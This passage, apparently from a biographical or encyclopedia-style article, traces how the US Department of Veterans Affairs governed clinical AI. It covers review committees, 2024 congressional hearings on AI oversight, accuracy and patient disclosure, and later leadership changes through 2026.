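The local AI oversight committee was meant to close this gap. It reviews AI that enters a medical centre through purchases, contracts or quality improvement, and checks it against the executive orders. For the sepsis tool, the committee could ask whether the study included enough elderly patients and who would check the alarms after launch, since a hospital's patients can change over time until a tool no longer suits them.

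**Regional and central review.** VA's regional networks and a central AI working group under its data governance council sat above the medical centres. Alterovitz told the subcommittee that these layers let VA sort projects by risk. Worthington wanted medical centres to decide on small or early pilots themselves, under consistent rules from the central office. The sepsis software would also need the security approvals that VA requires for any computer system handling veterans' data.

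### Pilots and evidence

The added IRB questions, the local committee and the model card were new and had not become routine across VA. At a hearing in January 2024, Alterovitz said the institute was piloting the oversight committee at four medical centres to see how it could expand. VA has more than 1,200 medical facilities. VHA's privacy director, Stephania Griffin, confirmed at the hearing that patients received no specific notice when AI analysed their information.

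Of the three steps, only the IRB questions have a known published evaluation. Makridis and colleagues reported that the questions made reviews quicker and simpler, and that reviewers had a more positive attitude and found it easier to judge a project's risks. They concluded that the pilot showed "efficacy in risk mitigation".

Eto, Miller and colleagues disputed that conclusion in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (2026). They argued that the pilot measured how reviewers felt about the process and did not show that a board had changed a decision or that participants were safer. This objection is sound, because a quicker review is an advantage only if it still catches the dangerous studies, and the VA pilot did not test that.

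Eto and colleagues also criticized the design. Researchers had to describe how transparent their system was, but reviewers had no criteria for judging the answer. Tools also received the same scrutiny at every stage of development. In the sepsis example, the questions were the same whether the software ran on old records or influenced patients' treatment, which puts them at much greater risk. Another weakness was the link to executive orders, which a new president can replace. The Trump administration reversed Biden's AI policy in January 2025, although Order 13960 was still in force in 2026.

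The critics were promoting their own method, which matches the review to the tool's stage of development. They reported that at least 21 institutions had adopted or adapted it, and that reviewers felt more confident when using it. These findings show that reviewers liked the method but, like VA's evidence, do not show that anyone was protected. Eto and colleagues nevertheless called the VA questions "an important early effort".

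## Chief AI officer: titles, questions from Congress and later posts

### Two chief AI officers

On his slides of 20 July 2023, Alterovitz called himself chief AI officer of VA. On 29 January 2024, Charles Worthington introduced himself to a House subcommittee as the department's chief AI officer and introduced Alterovitz as VHA's. The department-wide title therefore passed from Alterovitz to Worthington between those dates.

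President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required each agency to have one chief AI officer with primary responsibility for coordinating its use of AI, promoting new uses and managing the risks. The White House's Office of Management and Budget had to write the detailed rules, and published a draft in November and the final guidance in March 2024. Agencies also had to set up a senior AI governance board, keep an inventory of their AI uses, and add safeguards to any that could affect people's safety or rights. Worthington said in January 2024 that he and the deputy secretary would chair VA's board, which the department was still setting up.

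The order probably prompted the change of title. VA now needed one official for health care and benefits together, and Worthington was already its chief technology officer, while Alterovitz's institute belonged to VHA. But neither man explained the change at the hearing, and there is no known public announcement of it. Alterovitz kept the institute, so the change was not necessarily a demotion. Worthington later said that the institute followed new research and did some of its own, and that his own office took over when a tool was ready for tests with real veterans' data or in clinics.

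### Who could say no

The January hearing was the Subcommittee on Technology Modernization's third on privacy. VA had reported at least seven data breaches in about two years, affecting more than 4,000 veterans. The chairman, Matt Rosendale, a Montana Republican, complained that AI companies wanted Congress to worry about speculative threats to civilisation rather than practical problems. Worthington gave VA's opening statement, and Alterovitz was there to answer questions, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs.

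Rosendale said that VA's institute, working group, oversight committees and review boards seemed like "talking shops", and asked who decided what VA could use. Worthington replied that AI governance was at an early stage. So far VA's data governance council had considered each use, using the institute's assessments. Alterovitz pointed to the local and regional reviews below the council.

Rosendale then asked whether anyone had ever rejected a use of AI, and Worthington said he would have to check. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025) records a Subcommittee on Health hearing on 15 February, where Rosendale asked instead whether any veterans had rejected AI. Worthington knew of no examples. Neither hearing established whether VA had ever turned down a proposed use.

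Alterovitz gave Rosendale no example of a bad use of AI, but later in the hearing he described what could happen to a project that was inconsistent with the Trustworthy AI framework. Staff could make a "consistency plan", which meant going back for more answers and perhaps analysing more data. That is reasonable for a project whose faults the team can fix, but he did not say what would make VA stop a project.

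### How many tools were in use

Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked what veterans were getting from this work. Alterovitz had told him that the institute was working on 15 to 20 projects, so Self asked how many were in widespread use. Alterovitz said the institute usually joined at an early stage, and that a few projects had become pilots in up to about four medical centres. Self repeated the question. Alterovitz said that if "widespread" meant across the network, the answer was "maybe like three".

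Self asked whether those three tools were producing significant results, meaning better health care for veterans. Alterovitz said they were, and that some of the benefit was in efficiency and lower costs. He did not name the tools or give any measurements, so nobody outside VA could check his answer.

He also told Self that an AI Tech Sprint produced output in 90 days. A sprint can produce a prototype in that time, but routine use can take far longer. Charles Rockefeller, co-founder of the software company CuraPatient, testified in February that his company had won the first sprint, in 2019. It had since spent more than two years on the federal security certification for cloud services and had finished five of six planned connections to VA systems. More than four years after first meeting VA, the company had not yet started its pilots.

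In his second round of questions, Self asked why VA's counts of its AI uses differed from each other and from the earlier testimony. VA had given the House a list of 128 uses for the hearing and the Senate a list of 300, and it had described 21 uses as being at an advanced stage.

Worthington called the inventory "a work in progress". He said VA had compiled it at different times to comply with different memos from the budget office, and that it had been growing. Alterovitz tried to clarify what the numbers could mean, but Self cut him off, saying "I do not want a speculation, doctor". Self's larger complaint was that he could not tell who was in charge.

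Self's comparison caused part of the apparent contradiction, because the 15 to 20 projects were the institute's own. Alterovitz had checked that Self meant those projects before answering. The gap between 128 and 300 was real, and growth does not explain it well, because the shorter list, which VA had prepared for this hearing, was probably the newer one. Two weeks later Worthington told the health subcommittee that the 2023 inventory held more than 100 uses, of which 40 were in operation. VA may have defined "in operation" and "advanced" differently, but no one said so at either hearing.

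### Accuracy and responsibility

One VA project used software to search doctors' notes and other records for signs of suicide risk. Rosendale asked Alterovitz how prone it was to false positives and what level of accuracy he considered acceptable. Rosendale feared that a false positive could limit a veteran's freedoms, including gun ownership. Alterovitz agreed that the concerns needed attention and said a person always looked at the results, but he did not give an error rate or an acceptable level of accuracy.

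Human review is a safeguard, but the error rate still matters because suicide is rare. Suppose 100 patients out of 100,000 are in serious danger and the software flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it produces 4,995 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. Reviewers with enough time can dismiss the false alarms, but their review doesn't help the ten patients the software missed.

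Rosendale pointed out that the doctors' notes were themselves subjective. He also asked whether veterans might tell their doctors less if they knew software would search the notes. Alterovitz addressed only whether veterans knew about the searches.

In February, Carolyn Clancy gave some evidence on REACH VET, a separate suicide-prevention tool. She said VA had seen fewer suicide attempts and then fewer deaths from all causes, but that it was hard to tell which deaths were related to suicide. She did not give an error rate for REACH VET or clarify how accurate the notes software was.

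Clancy also told Rosendale that VA had no information showing AI could analyse tests more accurately than a doctor's eye. But VA's written testimony from January had cited a published 2022 trial in which doctors who used GI Genius, a commercial device, during colonoscopies missed half as many suspicious growths as doctors using the standard procedure. There were no published figures for the notes software.

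Another project used patients' genes and physical traits to predict how surgery would turn out. Rosendale asked what the surgeon's responsibility would be if the software advised against an operation. Alterovitz discussed scientific problems, such as how to measure a good surgical outcome and how genetic variants may differ between groups of patients, but he did not address the surgeon's responsibility. Greg Murphy, a urologist and congressman, raised the same issue in February, asking who would be liable if a doctor disagreed with the AI and the patient was harmed. Clancy stressed that AI should assist doctors, not replace them, but she did not say who would be liable.

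Alterovitz was more specific when the ranking Democrat, Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, asked about VA's move to a new electronic health record. Much of VA's health data did not follow standard definitions, and she asked how this affected AI. He said data could be lost when it was translated from one system to another, and that an extra password was enough to interrupt a doctor's normal routine. He said AI would work better the closer it was to the original flow of data. He did not explain how VA corrected for the variation in data definitions, and Worthington did not know how it affected the output of AI tools.

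Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican and a physician, asked whether VA trained AI on LAION, a large public collection of images from the web. Journalists had found that it contained photographs from medical records that patients had not agreed to share. Worthington had not heard of the collection. Alterovitz offered to reply later in writing and said VA had no standardised approach to the matter.

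### Telling veterans about AI

Rosendale's most persistent complaint was that VA did not tell patients when AI analysed their information. Griffin, the privacy director, replied that federal privacy law requires VA to explain how it collects, uses and shares health data, but does not distinguish between technologies.

Alterovitz said that research participants signed consent forms, that the institute was piloting model cards for tools outside research, and that VA published its inventory of AI uses online. Rosendale said VA still had no consistent disclosure process that veterans signed, and Alterovitz replied, "That is correct." Rosendale said this had to become a top priority.

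This was Alterovitz's clearest concession at either hearing, and it was accurate. A patient would have had to find the inventory, understand it and work out which tools applied to their care. Worthington conceded in February that the inventory was "a pretty technical document" and that VA would have to make it understandable.

By then Rosendale wanted a date, but Worthington said VHA's ethics staff were still working on the question and had no specific deadline. Rosendale replied that using AI without telling veterans was "dangerous" and "dishonest". Worthington's difficulty was that much of VA's AI arrived as new features in existing products, such as software that helps radiologists read chest scans. VA would have to decide which of these features needed separate notice and which were already covered by its ordinary rules on medical care.

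A month later, the budget office's final guidance met part of Rosendale's demand. For uses that affected people's rights, agencies had to notify anyone who received an unfavourable decision because of AI, a much narrower requirement than notifying every patient whose records a model analyses.

### What Alterovitz added in February

Alterovitz spoke only a few times at the February hearing. Julia Brownley, the ranking Democrat, described him as new to VA, although he had been its AI director for four and a half years. When she asked how VA compared with private hospitals, Worthington placed it in "the middle of the pack", and Clancy thought it might be further ahead.

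Alterovitz said progress was uneven. He argued that VA was well ahead with AI in medical devices because VHA's biomedical engineers already handled those devices. Tools that had to connect several computer systems, and needed several parts of the department to cooperate, were harder to introduce, and VA was still looking for efficient ways to do so. His account fits the history of the sprint winners better than a single ranking does.

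He also said VA was ahead on trustworthy AI, and that some of its work had ended up in executive orders and legislation or had supported them, though he did not say which ones. Federal policy also influenced VA, which had built its own framework largely from earlier federal orders and guidance.

Asked how VA kept up with new research, Alterovitz said hospitals needed research to give their methods a scientific basis, and researchers had to work with hospitals from the start if they wanted their results used. Miller-Meeks was concerned about coordination, as her subcommittee had heard that regional networks were running AI projects that sometimes duplicated VHA's. She also said it was difficult to see VA's progress on the four goals of its 2021 strategy, and asked for published measures. Worthington liked the idea and said VA would update the strategy in the coming year.

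### The National Institutes of Health and after

Evan Carey replaced Alterovitz at the institute some time after April 2024. According to his biography from the U.S. Congress, Carey had worked for VA as a statistician since 2012 and had been chief data scientist and deputy director of the institute's network of medical centres since 2023. The biography does not explain why the post became vacant.

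Alterovitz's next known post was at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main agency for medical research. GovCIO Media's *VHA’s AI Chief Led NIH’s New AI RFI* reports that he was NIH's first chief AI officer for about three months and then returned to VA. At NIH, he helped lead work on a plan for AI in biomedical research, which the agency opened for public comment on 3 June. The plan's aims ranged from ordinary data analysis to "fully autonomous, self-documenting biomedical AI beings". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) dated its reply to NIH 14 July 2025, so the request, and probably his time at NIH, fell in the first half of that year. The NIH post therefore does not explain why Carey had replaced him at the institute in 2024.

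GovCIO calls Alterovitz VHA's AI chief in the article's headline, which suggests that he went back to his old title. He had not gone back to running the institute by that September, when Carey was still its acting director. No reliable public source confirms that Alterovitz has since left VA or taken a job at a technology company.

### VA's AI oversight in 2025 and 2026

The institute had started in VA's research office, but by September 2025 it was part of VHA's new Digital Health Office, which also covers telehealth, wearable devices and health IT. VA lists Nadia Smith as the office's acting chief, tasked with establishing it. The move put the institute closer to the people who run clinical technology, as Alterovitz had recommended in February 2024.

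The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order but kept the chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories in its own guidance of April 2025. That September, Worthington and Carey represented VA at another Subcommittee on Technology Modernization hearing on the department's use of AI (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Witness List*, 2025).

In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on generative AI (which produces text or images on request) at VA and other agencies. Officials described trouble complying with existing federal policies, finding technical resources and money, and keeping their own rules up to date. These problems were found across the government, so they are weak evidence about VA in particular.

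In a preliminary memorandum of January 2026 about AI chat tools in clinical settings, VA's inspector general found that VHA had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking or resolving the risks of generative AI. VHA relied on informal cooperation between the institute's acting director and the department's chief AI officer. The two officials had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they authorised the chat tools for clinical use.

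The memorandum shows that the local oversight committees Alterovitz had described to Congress two years earlier had not become a standard process for all of VHA. It is not a judgement on his management, because Carey was running the institute by then. In March 2026 Worthington, who had joined VA in 2017, announced that he was leaving (Nextgov, *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure*, 2026). VA then had to replace one of the two officials whose cooperation the arrangement depended on.
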